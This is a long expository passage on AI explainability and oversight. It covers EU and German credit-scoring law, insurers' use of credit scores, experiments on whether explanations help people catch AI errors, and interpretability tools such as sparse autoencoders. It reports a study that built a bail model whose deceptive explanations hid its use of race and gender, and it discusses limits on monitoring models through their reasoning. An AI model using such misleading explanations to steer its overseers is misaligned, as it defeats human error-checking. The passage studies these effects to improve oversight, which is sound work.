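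*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes. People can check their own data better than anyone else can. From a full list, they can see that the bank has the wrong address, but not whether the address affected the decision.

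### The €10 phone contract

In Austria a mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute was still going on more than five years after an Austrian federal court first ruled in her favour. These facts come from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

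Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. This explanation is reassuring because equal weighting is easy to understand and sounds fair. In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the company had not told her enough to understand how it had arrived at the score. The company argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. When CK tried to have the ruling enforced, the city authorities in Vienna decided that the company had already met its obligation, although it had told her nothing new.

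A second Austrian court, which heard her appeal, suspected that the explanation was wrong as well as thin. The information CK had received showed that she had very good credit, but the assessment sent to the phone company had apparently rated her a bad risk for €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the data about her, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different people get the same value. So that she could check the answers, the expert also wanted a list of the scores that the scoring company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

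The Austrian judges asked the Court of Justice whether European data protection law gave CK a right to all this. They pointed out that a right to an explanation would be useless if companies could give a false one.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. If CK's two results did differ, the company has to explain how it reached the one that counted against her.

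The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This amounts to removing the problems one at a time from the real applicant's file, as in the machine-learned example above. It avoids the baseline problem because it doesn't compare the applicant with an average one. But usually any of several changes would have worked, and the company can choose which to mention. The most effective change might also be one the applicant can't make, such as being ten years older.

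CK may never see the formula. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The ruling also bars general exclusions like the one in Austrian law, which as a rule denied people access if it would endanger a business secret.

This division of labour seems sensible. A short account of the main factors is about as much as most applicants can use, but checking whether it is true requires the formula and the data to recalculate the score. The Court of Justice stopped short of ordering anyone to do that. It described the handover as a way to balance CK's rights against other people's, although the Austrian judges had also asked about independent verification. An authority that has the material can still recalculate the score, and European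 law lets it demand whatever information its work requires.

The duty extends to credit agencies because of an earlier case involving SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a score counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. Without that ruling, the phone company could have said that it didn't know how the score worked, and the agency could have said that it hadn't refused anybody.

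### SCHUFA changes the score

By its own count, SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany. Unusually, it has replaced its scores with one that it can explain.

Under SCHUFA's old system, in place since 2006, people who asked about themselves saw a "basic score", while companies received separate scores for their own industries. SCHUFA's chief executive described the basic score as a weighted average that "does not actually play a role" in decisions, according to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*. Customers who worked out how to improve it had therefore improved a score that lenders did not use. CK's complaint was much the same, but at SCHUFA the mismatch was routine and affected all customers.

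SCHUFA's new credit score started on 17 March 2026, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. SCHUFA says the score runs from 100 to 999 points and is based on twelve criteria, whose points people can add up themselves. The older method used about 250 pieces of data. According to the law firm PwC Legal, having no payment problems adds 264 points. Consumers and companies now see the same number, which SCHUFA advertises as the world's first completely transparent credit score.

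Customers can see every criterion in a score like this and how many points each one earned them, so the calculation explains the score and nobody has to choose among Shapley values and baselines. SCHUFA may have given up some accuracy, since a model with 250 inputs can pick up patterns that a sum of points for twelve criteria cannot. An overseer would want to know how large any loss is and how it varies across groups of people, which can't be learned by adding up the points.

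The new score explains a lending decision only if the lender uses it. In an undated answer to customers, *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?*, SCHUFA reported that about 25% of its business clients had switched, including eight of the 100 largest, and that it expected about 50% to have done so by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before switching. Until a bank switches, customers it refuses can look up a transparent score that played no part in the decision. According to heise online, SCHUFA's plan also left out some lenders' individually tailored models.

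Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) collected complaints about the new SCHUFA score between March and May 2026 and published them in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). Advisers pick out striking cases, so the collection cannot show how common the problems are. One man with no debts and more than €300,000 available felt that his score of 695 was unfair. Others had dropped from "excellent" to "acceptable" though their finances had not changed, and when they asked why, they got general remarks about the method or no reply.

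Some of that confusion was probably unavoidable. SCHUFA warned people that the old and new scores were not comparable, and a list of twelve criteria cannot explain why someone's new score is lower than their old one.

Many of the other complaints were about criteria that people could now see. People asked why they should lose points for changing banks to avoid fees, and what their flat had to do with their finances. A 22-year-old objected that the score treated being young as a risk. Another customer, who saw that the score gave points for the age of the oldest credit card, asked whether living on credit for longer was supposed to be better. These complaints look more like signs that people understood the score and disagreed with it than signs that it is hard to follow, which is how vzbv counts them. Under the old system, nobody could have complained about the credit card criterion in such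 detail.

If people with old credit cards do repay more reliably, SCHUFA could answer such objections with evidence of it. The points alone show that the card counts but not why, just as an American lender can list "age of automobile" without explaining why it matters.

The federation also reports that some people feel forced to avoid switching suppliers in case it hurts their score. This is a drawback of telling people how a system works, and perhaps a worse one than the cheating companies usually warn about, since sensible customers should compare prices. German television's Tagesschau called the new score more transparent but above all a marketing success, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*. From November 2026 a new section of Germany's data protection law, § 37a, sets requirements for scoring in general, but vzbv doubts whether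 it will reliably cover every external credit score.

### Why credit scores predict insurance claims

Many American car insurers charge people with low credit scores more because those people make more claims. The connection is less obvious than it is in lending, since it isn't clear why someone who pays bills late should cost more to insure as a driver. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied how policymakers dealt with that question in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019). According to the sociology website The Society Pages, she drew on 28 hours of testimony and thousands of pages of records from state, congressional and professional debates and investigations.

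The insurers' main defence was "actuarial fairness", meaning that a price is fair if it reflects how much a customer is likely to cost. On this view, it is enough that the score predicts claims. According to Kiviat (2021), *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, policymakers also had to be convinced of a palatable causal link between credit and claims. They wanted to know, too, that the score did not lump together people who had been irresponsible with money and people whose bad credit was not their fault.

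Several causal explanations fit the same statistics. Perhaps people who are careless about credit card payments are also careless drivers, which would make a higher price look deserved. Or perhaps people who are short of money claim for small damage that richer drivers would pay for themselves, which would make the higher price look like a charge for being poor. The score predicts claims equally well either way, and insurers would make the same profit.

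Kiviat found that whether policymakers accepted the practice depended heavily on the choice of theory. They resisted when a theory suggested that the market was holding people accountable for things that were not really their fault, or when the score's mathematical distinctions did not match their own ideas of good and bad behaviour. The carelessness theory is therefore reassuring, because a legislator who believes it has no reason to keep questioning the practice.

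Policymakers who did object sought rules for "extraordinary life circumstances", which would stop insurers from penalising customers whose credit had suffered because of an event such as the death of a spouse or child. Kiviat calls this de-commensuration. The exemption removes bereaved customers from the scale on which the score had placed them alongside reckless ones.

The public seems to reason in a similar way. Kiviat surveyed 1,095 American adults about a hypothetical car insurer and lender that used various kinds of personal data, and told them that the companies' statistics showed every kind to be predictive. For each company, respondents rated the fairness of using 16 kinds of data on a five-point scale, and they explained some of their ratings. They broadly agreed that some kinds were acceptable and others were not, but disagreed strongly about many in between. Their explanations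 focused on whether the data had a logical connection to the outcome and whether the company was grouping together people who deserved different treatment.

Encouragingly, most people are not satisfied by being told that something is predictive. But respondents who see a logical connection have not tested it, and may have got the idea from the company. Kiviat expects companies to try to change people's minds. If a convincing story about the link is enough to satisfy people, an insurer has more to gain from finding one than from opening its model to inspection.

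### What the exemptions left unchecked

The demand for a causal story did improve oversight in one way. Without it, the debate would have ended with the statistics, and no one would have asked about widows. Hearings brought out facts, missing from every insurer's data, about how people end up with bad credit, and some customers gained protection that a more accurate score could not have given them.

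But the exemptions address only why a particular person's score is low. Policymakers could write an exemption for bereavement without ever finding out why low scores are associated with more claims.

An insurer's own records could help show whether drivers with low credit scores drive worse or just claim more often. Suppose 100 drivers with low scores and 100 with high scores drive equally well, and each group has ten minor scrapes a year. If the first group claims for eight of them and the second for four, the low scorers look twice as risky. The gap should then be large for small repairs but mostly disappear when somebody else is hurt, because the injured person will claim regardless of the driver's bank balance. If low scorers are worse drivers, the gap should appear in both kinds of claim. A regulator could check the score by asking for this comparison. Legislators can legitimately choose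 between the two explanations on grounds of fairness, but that choice cannot show which one is true.

According to The Society Pages' summary of Kiviat's finding, policymakers object to predictive systems when the results clash with their assumptions about good and bad behaviour, not because the systems are mysterious or confusing. If that is right, opacity alone prompts little scrutiny, and a score that punished people policymakers already saw as badly behaved could go unexamined for a long time.

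Testimony records only what people were willing to say in public. A legislator whose voters were angry about their premiums might talk about the undeserving and the unlucky because it sounds better, and an insurer's witness might repeat a theory about careful drivers without believing it, as the streaming agencies' managers did with their rules. The documents also cannot show what the same legislators would have done if they had heard only one of the theories. Experiments can test that, and whether an explanation raises people's trust without making them any better at finding mistakes.

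Lenders make similar exceptions informally. Kiviat's history of credit scoring cites a study of banks, credit unions and community lenders whose staff often tried to get the story behind a low score, looking for extenuating circumstances and noting whether the applicant was polite and punctual. Relying on these stories probably helped some good borrowers, but it also brought back some of the personal judgement that officials had recommended scoring to remove.

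Exceptions of this sort help people who can point to a recognisable misfortune, such as a death in the family. A driver whose credit is poor only because they have always been badly paid has no extraordinary circumstance to report, and so keeps paying the higher premium. The legislature has debated the score behind that premium at length but may never have checked it.

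## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

We can't tell from the records of the debates on credit scores whether a reassuring story stopped anyone from asking more questions, but controlled experiments can test for this kind of effect.

### Trust, prediction and catching mistakes

Experiments on explanations measure three things that are easy to confuse. Trust is how much people say they would rely on a system, or how often they accept its answers. Prediction is whether they can tell what the system will do with a case they haven't seen. Error-catching is whether they notice when the system is wrong. A loan officer might trust a credit model and correctly predict that it will refuse applicants who use most of their available credit, yet fail to notice that it scored the wrong applicant's file.

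Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses "utility" to mean whether an explanation helps people do what they are trying to do, such as make better decisions. An explanation can be clear and convincing without having utility, which for an overseer mostly means help with catching errors.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether explanations help people catch errors. Suppose a system is right 95 times out of 100. Someone who accepts every answer is also right 95 times but catches no errors, while someone who catches all five errors but wrongly rejects ten good answers is right only 90 times. The useful studies therefore report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

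### Reasons without content

The psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues ran the best-known experiment on empty explanations, described in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978). An experimenter approached 120 people at a university photocopier and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real reason (being in a rush), and others an empty one (needing to make copies).

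When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without a reason, 93% agreed with the empty one and 94% with the real one. With 20 pages, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%. People often retell only the five-page result, but the empty reason made no difference when the favour was larger. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes regulators will look harder when more is at stake. The five-page groups had only about 15 people each, so the rise from 60% to 93% is a difference of about five people.

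For *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked Yale students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. After writing out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, the students rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence an "illusion of explanatory depth" and found it much weaker for facts and procedures, where people can more easily tell whether they know the answer.

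A device you can see and handle seems to be particularly misleading, because its visible parts feel like an explanation. The experiment also suggests that an overseer who has just heard a convincing account of a model can easily test it by trying to write down how the model gets from the input to the output and noting which steps the account leaves out.

### Early experiments with software

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), by Malin Eiband and colleagues, applied Langer's idea to an app that recommended food. Ten people got real explanations, ten got empty ones and ten got none. Those who got empty explanations reported about as much trust as those who got real ones, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

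*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports much larger experiments, with 3,800 participants in all. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each one. Some saw how the model weighted each fact, and others saw only its prediction. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output. But people who saw a model's weights were worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, such as for an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers took up people's attention.

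The explanation contained nothing false and helped people predict the model more accurately, but they caught fewer of its mistakes. This is perhaps the most awkward result for the view that transparency improves oversight.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer law school admission test questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved people's results, but explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

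Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani tested deliberately misleading explanations in *"How do I fool you?"* (2020). They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then produced explanations that closely matched its decisions but mentioned only acceptable factors correlated with race and gender. Participants who knew the law on bail were far more willing to trust the model after reading these explanations than after reading one that mentioned race and gender. This works because checking an explanation against the model's decisions can't reveal which of two correlated factors the model used. An American lender who did the same would violate Regulation B, but an examiner would need access to the model to prove it.

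### When people can predict an algorithm

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) identifies when a simple story about a complicated system is right. The researchers built 25 algorithms that rank social media posts, recruited 1,250 Americans, and assigned about 50 to each algorithm. They published their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting the data.

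Each participant saw a feed of political posts from Twitter in the order their algorithm had ranked them, without being told what the algorithm did. For practice, participants then saw two new posts, chose the one they thought the algorithm would rank higher, and learned whether they were right. Finally, they did the same task without feedback. Someone who guessed would be right half the time.

The researchers expected people to do well only when an algorithm met three conditions:

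- It is *available*, meaning that the idea behind it comes readily to mind. Ranking by likes is available. Ranking by the proportion of commas in a post isn't, because hardly anyone would think of it.
- It is *compact*, meaning that people can hold it in mind as a single idea. One algorithm ranked popular posts by how well they were written and unpopular posts by how badly they were written. Someone who thought good writing won would be right about the popular posts and wrong about the rest.
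- It is *aligned*, meaning that the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. Ranking by likes stops being aligned if the algorithm adds random noise to the counts.

People chose correctly 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the others. Every algorithm that met all three had a result of at least 79.6%, and none of the others exceeded 61.6%.

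Meeting two of the conditions was only slightly better than meeting none. The coefficients Popowski and colleagues published for their logistic regression imply that a typical participant has a 48% chance of choosing correctly when an algorithm meets none of the conditions, between 53% and 58% when it meets two, and 89% when it meets all three.

The algorithm's technical complexity mattered much less. Three of the five algorithms that met every condition used large machine-learning models to judge whether a post was toxic, well written or presented as fact. People predicted these well, because "it puts the nastiest posts at the top" is a good description of a neural network that ranks by toxicity. People did little better than chance on an algorithm that only counted words like "I" and "we".

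The evidence is not enough to show that the three conditions are both necessary and sufficient. The alignment condition is nearly true by definition, since people who apply the same idea in the same way as the algorithm will agree with it, and nobody can predict random noise. The researchers also decided which algorithms met which conditions, and some of the algorithms were rather contrived. The two posts in each pair came from very different places in the ranking, which made the choice easier than it would be in a real feed.

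Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described their algorithm more or less correctly, and 125 of those had an algorithm that met all three conditions. Among people whose algorithm did not use likes, replies or views, 44% thought it did. Likes, replies and views appear under every post, so they come to mind first. Consultants who tell creators to watch their engagement figures may be right, but creators would probably find the advice plausible even if it were wrong.

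Some participants did well with a wrong theory of the algorithm. One always put the shorter post first and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. The ranking by writing quality agreed with a ranking by politeness on 85% of pairs. Someone who believed it ranked by politeness would therefore do well, and would go wrong mainly on well-written rude posts and badly written polite ones, which are the cases an inspector would need to know about.

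Other participants protected a failing theory by making it vaguer. One started with a theory based on the date, got a few practice questions wrong, and ended up with a mixture of the date, replies, retweets, likes and political content. These participants seldom explained how the factors combined, so almost any ranking would fit their theories. Practice therefore could not prove them wrong, much as an unsuccessful streamer could not prove the agencies' checklist wrong.

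Popowski and colleagues did not test real platforms' feeds, but they expect many of them to fail the compactness condition. Twitter's 2023 formula, which combined many different actions, looks like an example. The researchers also warn that predicting an algorithm differs from detecting its errors, which often requires knowing how it works internally. The theory that a feed shows popular posts and pushes down inappropriate ones is good enough for someone who is browsing, but someone who writes about recovering from self-harm needs to know which posts the algorithm treats as inappropriate.

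### Explanations written by language models

Chatbots attach a fluent explanation to almost every answer, including the wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of these explanations in a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water, with help from an AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half included an explanation, and half included links to sources. The eight answers covered every combination of these three features.

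When no sources were given, adding an explanation raised people's agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. People agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so the wrong answer usually looked more plausible. The percentages would be different with easier questions.

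The researchers also asked participants whether they wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question. When a wrong answer came with neither an explanation nor sources, 65% wrote one, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation. This is about as direct a measurement as anyone has made of an explanation making people less likely to look further. Part of the difference may be innocent, because some of the follow-up questions may have just asked "why?", which the explanation had already answered. But the explanation justified a false answer, and most people who saw it asked nothing further.

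Contradictions in an explanation can also reveal that the answer is wrong. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contained one. For instance, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time in these cases, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, so the gap could partly come from differences between the questions.

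*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. The 125 participants, who had finished high school, judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning at length before answering. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

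| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would accept both about equally often, so the gap between the two rates would be about zero. People who saw the model's full reasoning accepted as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation, and many more right ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. These figures don't really support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped, and that the model's reasoning persuaded people whether or not the answer was correct.

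The advantage of the two-sided arguments in catching errors is also shaky. Each group had 25 people who each judged four wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is a difference of about seven judgements out of a hundred. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large roughly three times in ten. Asking a model to argue against its own answer is a sensible idea that deserves a larger test.

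Participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided arguments got the most positive ratings (83%), although a different model had written them after the answer was given. The full reasoning got the fewest (56.5%), although it was the only text DeepSeek R1 had produced on the way to its answer. When participants found that reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful. A company that chose its explanations by asking users which they found helpful could end up with the least informative kind.

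### Missing steps and confident words

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice errors planted in an AI's explanations. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short story, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants then judged whether the reasoning contained an error.

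People flagged 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the missing steps. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of the 39% were probably false alarms. Readers can find a contradiction in the text itself, but to spot a missing step they have to know what should be there. Missing steps were also the most common fault the researchers found in reasoning that six AI models produced on their own.

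Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing steps too obvious to mention. But overseers should worry about omissions most, since a company that wants to reassure a regulator has little need to contradict itself or invent anything. It can describe the parts of a system that work well and leave out the others. The Dutch intelligence officers' slides, for example, omitted the source of the advice.

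AI checkers had the same weakness. The six models found between 30% and 68% of the missing steps when the researchers gave them a list of error types to look for. Telling a model to look specifically for omissions raised detection to 90%, but the model also flagged half of the sound explanations.

The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations by adding words like "might" or "definitely". People reported errors in 50% of the explanations with a hedged tone, 47% with a neutral tone and 40.5% with a confident one, while their trust hardly changed. These averages seem to include explanations without errors, so part of the difference may be that people raised fewer false alarms when the tone was confident. If a confident tone does make people report fewer real errors, an agency that removes hedges from its advice to gain customers will also get less scrutiny.

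Trust was more closely tied to the AI's verdict than to its reasoning. People who agreed with the AI's moral judgement tended to trust it (correlation 0.82). People who missed an error in the explanation trusted the AI about as much as people whose explanation had no error. They had no reason to trust it less, so asking people how much they trust a system is a weak test of an explanation.

### Reading a model's reasoning

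Some researchers hope that overseers can monitor AI models by reading their reasoning. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which parts of the reasoning affect what the model writes next. They took reasoning that two models had written about easy arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model continue from there. If the meaning of the next sentence changed, they counted that sentence as dependent on the deleted one. The models always chose the most likely next word, so chance could not cause the change.

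Eighty participants, all with university degrees, answered 50 questions each. For each question, they saw the reasoning up to a certain sentence and picked which of four earlier sentences that sentence depended on. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Education and experience with AI made no difference.

One of the problems asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The model wrote that each sprint is 60 metres. The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model would have started to plan its approach instead. Most readers would look to a different earlier sentence, one that mentions the 60 metres.

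The result shows only that people are bad at predicting the model's next sentence, which doesn't necessarily mean they misunderstand how it reached its answer. In this example, the model could easily have planned first, mentioned the 60 metres later and reached the same total. Even so, readers who feel they can follow a model's reasoning sentence by sentence are probably mistaken, much as the Yale students were about how well they understood zips. Whether the written reasoning matches what the model computes is a separate, technical question.

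### Where explanations helped

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues found that the format of an explanation clearly affected how many errors people caught. The 125 participants each checked ten worked solutions to school-level arithmetic problems and said whether the solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. With ordinary step-by-step text, they caught 73.5% of the errors. Three interactive versions put the facts of the problem in a side panel and gave each quantity its own colour. People caught 80.6% when they could click through the text one step at a time, 82.5% when the solution looked like a short computer program, and 85.6% when it was a diagram with arrows. They also took less time with the diagram, 58 seconds per problem compared with 65 for the plain text.

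Every version contained the same reasoning, so the gain came from making it easier to check. Participants knew enough to check it because the problems needed only school arithmetic and the mistake was always in a step they could see. The experiment had no group without an explanation, and 450 of the 500 solutions in the pool contained a planted error, a far higher rate than people meet in practice.

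Sources also helped in the experiment with Theta. Without an explanation, they cut people's agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right ones from 67% to 73%. When Kim and colleagues added an explanation to the sources, agreement with wrong answers went back up to 77%. Most of the benefit can't have come from reading the sources, because 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. Some said that sources made an answer more credible and that missing sources were a warning sign. Judging answers this way works only when the sources are good, as they were in this experiment.

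Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made the evidence much easier to consult. Their 208 participants checked eight claims, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI gave a verdict, a percentage for how certain it was and, for two of the three groups, a written explanation. Two documents the AI had used were one click away on the same screen. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and asking for more research.

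Almost everyone opened at least some of the documents, and 64% opened both for every claim. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, a much wider gap than in the exam experiment. The explanations made no reliable difference to this. People used 35.5% of wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict, and 32% with an explanation of why the AI was uncertain.

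The explanations did reduce the share of participants who opened all the documents, from 83% without an explanation to 55% and 57% in the groups that had one. People who trusted the AI more also said they used the evidence less. Reading less did no measurable harm here, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents and one document was often enough. It could do harm when an explanation leaves out the document that matters.

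In an early trial of the same experiment, the first few participants had unlimited time and only had to say whether each claim was true. They read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then added a five-minute limit and changed the question so that participants would pay attention to the AI. Given enough time and the documents, people may not need the explanation.

The difference between these results and the discouraging ones seems to be whether people could check something for themselves. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that explanations are useful to the extent that they help people verify the answer. Arithmetic students could redo the sum and fact-checkers could read the document, but participants facing an exam problem they couldn't solve had to judge the explanation by how it sounded. The apartment experiment also partly fits, because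 a list of weights doesn't help anyone work out what an apartment is worth.

This comparison spans studies with different tasks, participants and definitions of an error, and no study randomly assigned people to a checkable or an uncheckable task. The conclusion is therefore an educated guess, though the results for sources in the Theta experiment are consistent with it.

### Volunteers and regulators

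None of the participants in these experiments were regulators, auditors or legislators doing their own jobs. Most of the recent participants were people who take online studies for pay, such as $5 for 20 minutes of predicting feeds. They had minutes to decide and lost at most a small bonus if they were wrong. A regulator may have months, legal powers and specialist staff. Langer's 20-page result suggests that people are less likely to accept an empty reason when agreeing inconveniences them, but a regulator who approves a bad model doesn't bear the consequences in the way that someone who lets another person use the photocopier first does.

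The experimenters also knew the right answer. A bank examiner who asks whether a lending model is fair has no known answer to check against, and there may be no single error to find. The fault could be a pattern across thousands of decisions, each of which has a reasonable explanation. An experiment on whether people catch a wrong sum is weak evidence of whether they would notice such a pattern.

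Half of the answers were wrong in the experiments with Theta, the exam problems and the windmill claims. That error rate makes it easier to get results from a small sample, but it is unrealistically high. The best current models would get many of these questions right, so a person checking them might see dozens of correct answers before a wrong one. People probably become less alert in those conditions, and a persuasive explanation could then do more harm than the experiments suggest.

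Other features of the laboratory probably make people look worse at catching errors than a regulator would be. Theta's users could not search the web and never got replies to their follow-up questions, whereas the Austrian court in the Dun & Bradstreet case could appoint an expert. If being able to check is what matters, a regulator who can demand the data is in a much better position than a volunteer, unless the explanation persuades the regulator that there is no need to ask.

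The laboratory studies also leave out the organisation around the overseer. No participant had a commander who ended the discussion, as the Dutch police officers did, or dealt with a company that had lawyers and a reason to omit information.

An agency could run a more relevant experiment on its own staff. It could build a dozen lending models, plant a known fault in half of them, and have examiners review each one with either a company-style explanation or only the data. It could then count the faults examiners found and how often they asked for more documents before signing off. The second count would show whether the explanation had reassured them.

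## Technical tests of explanations of language models

Researchers who study a language model from the inside have much better access than the search consultants or the Dutch intelligence officers had. They can record every number the model computes, change some of them and run the model again. Secrecy isn't an obstacle if they work for the company that built the model, or if the company has published it. But the model does billions of unlabeled calculations for each word, which makes it hard to tell what any of them is for.

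Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's internal activity, usually in five steps. Researchers record the activity, split it into features, label each feature, trace how the features affect each other, and write a sentence about what they found. Most people outside the field, including lawmakers, see only that sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

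### Information a model holds but may not use

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In the layer of Google's Gemma-2-9b that Kim, Lee and colleagues studied in *DECODE* (2026), the list has 3,584 numbers. People can't interpret a single list by reading it, so researchers run many passages through the model and look for patterns.

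The choice of passages can create a pattern. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues demonstrated this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of an early Google language model. They collected the sentences that most activated individual neurons, each of which produces one number in a layer. Sentences from one body of text would suggest a clear concept, but sentences from another would suggest a different one for the same neuron. Someone who had used only one collection would have written a confident and wrong description. Checking another collection of text is an easy way to avoid this mistake.

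A model can also hold information without using it. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the activations, such as whether a film review is positive. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The leaked Google documents had the same limitation, because they listed data that Google stored but didn't show which of it the ranking used.

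### Splitting the activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If *x* is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes feature strengths *f* and then a reconstruction *x̂*:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights *W* and *b*. The autoencoder that Kim and colleagues examined has 16,384 features for Gemma's 3,584 numbers. Typically, fewer than 1% of an autoencoder's features are active on any token.

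Training a sparse autoencoder balances accuracy against simplicity. A common version minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, λ, times the total strength of the active features. If λ is 0.1, a rough reconstruction with an error of 4 and a total strength of 10 has a loss of 4 + 1 = 5, while a closer one with an error of 1 and a total strength of 50 has a loss of 1 + 5 = 6, so the autoencoder learns the rough one. Training therefore favours a simple description of the model, and that description omits whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

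It can also divide a concept in odd places. One of Kim's experts found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another that responded to "state". Each looked sensible alone, but comparing them showed that the "sta" feature covered every such word except "state", for no apparent reason. Switching off that feature to stop the model from processing "sta" words would have left "state" unaffected.

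### Neat features from untrained networks

Before training, a network's weights are random, so it has learned nothing. Thomas Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to such networks in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). An automated labelling system rated the features from random networks about as interpretable as those from trained ones. This can happen because text is itself structured, and a random network transforms its input but keeps information about which words it received. A sparse autoencoder can therefore still find a feature that responds to one particular word.

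*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 brain-scanning experiment. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found areas of the fish's brain that appeared to respond, because the scientists had made many comparisons without correcting for their number. At the usual 5% threshold, 200 comparisons with no real effect will produce about ten "significant" results.

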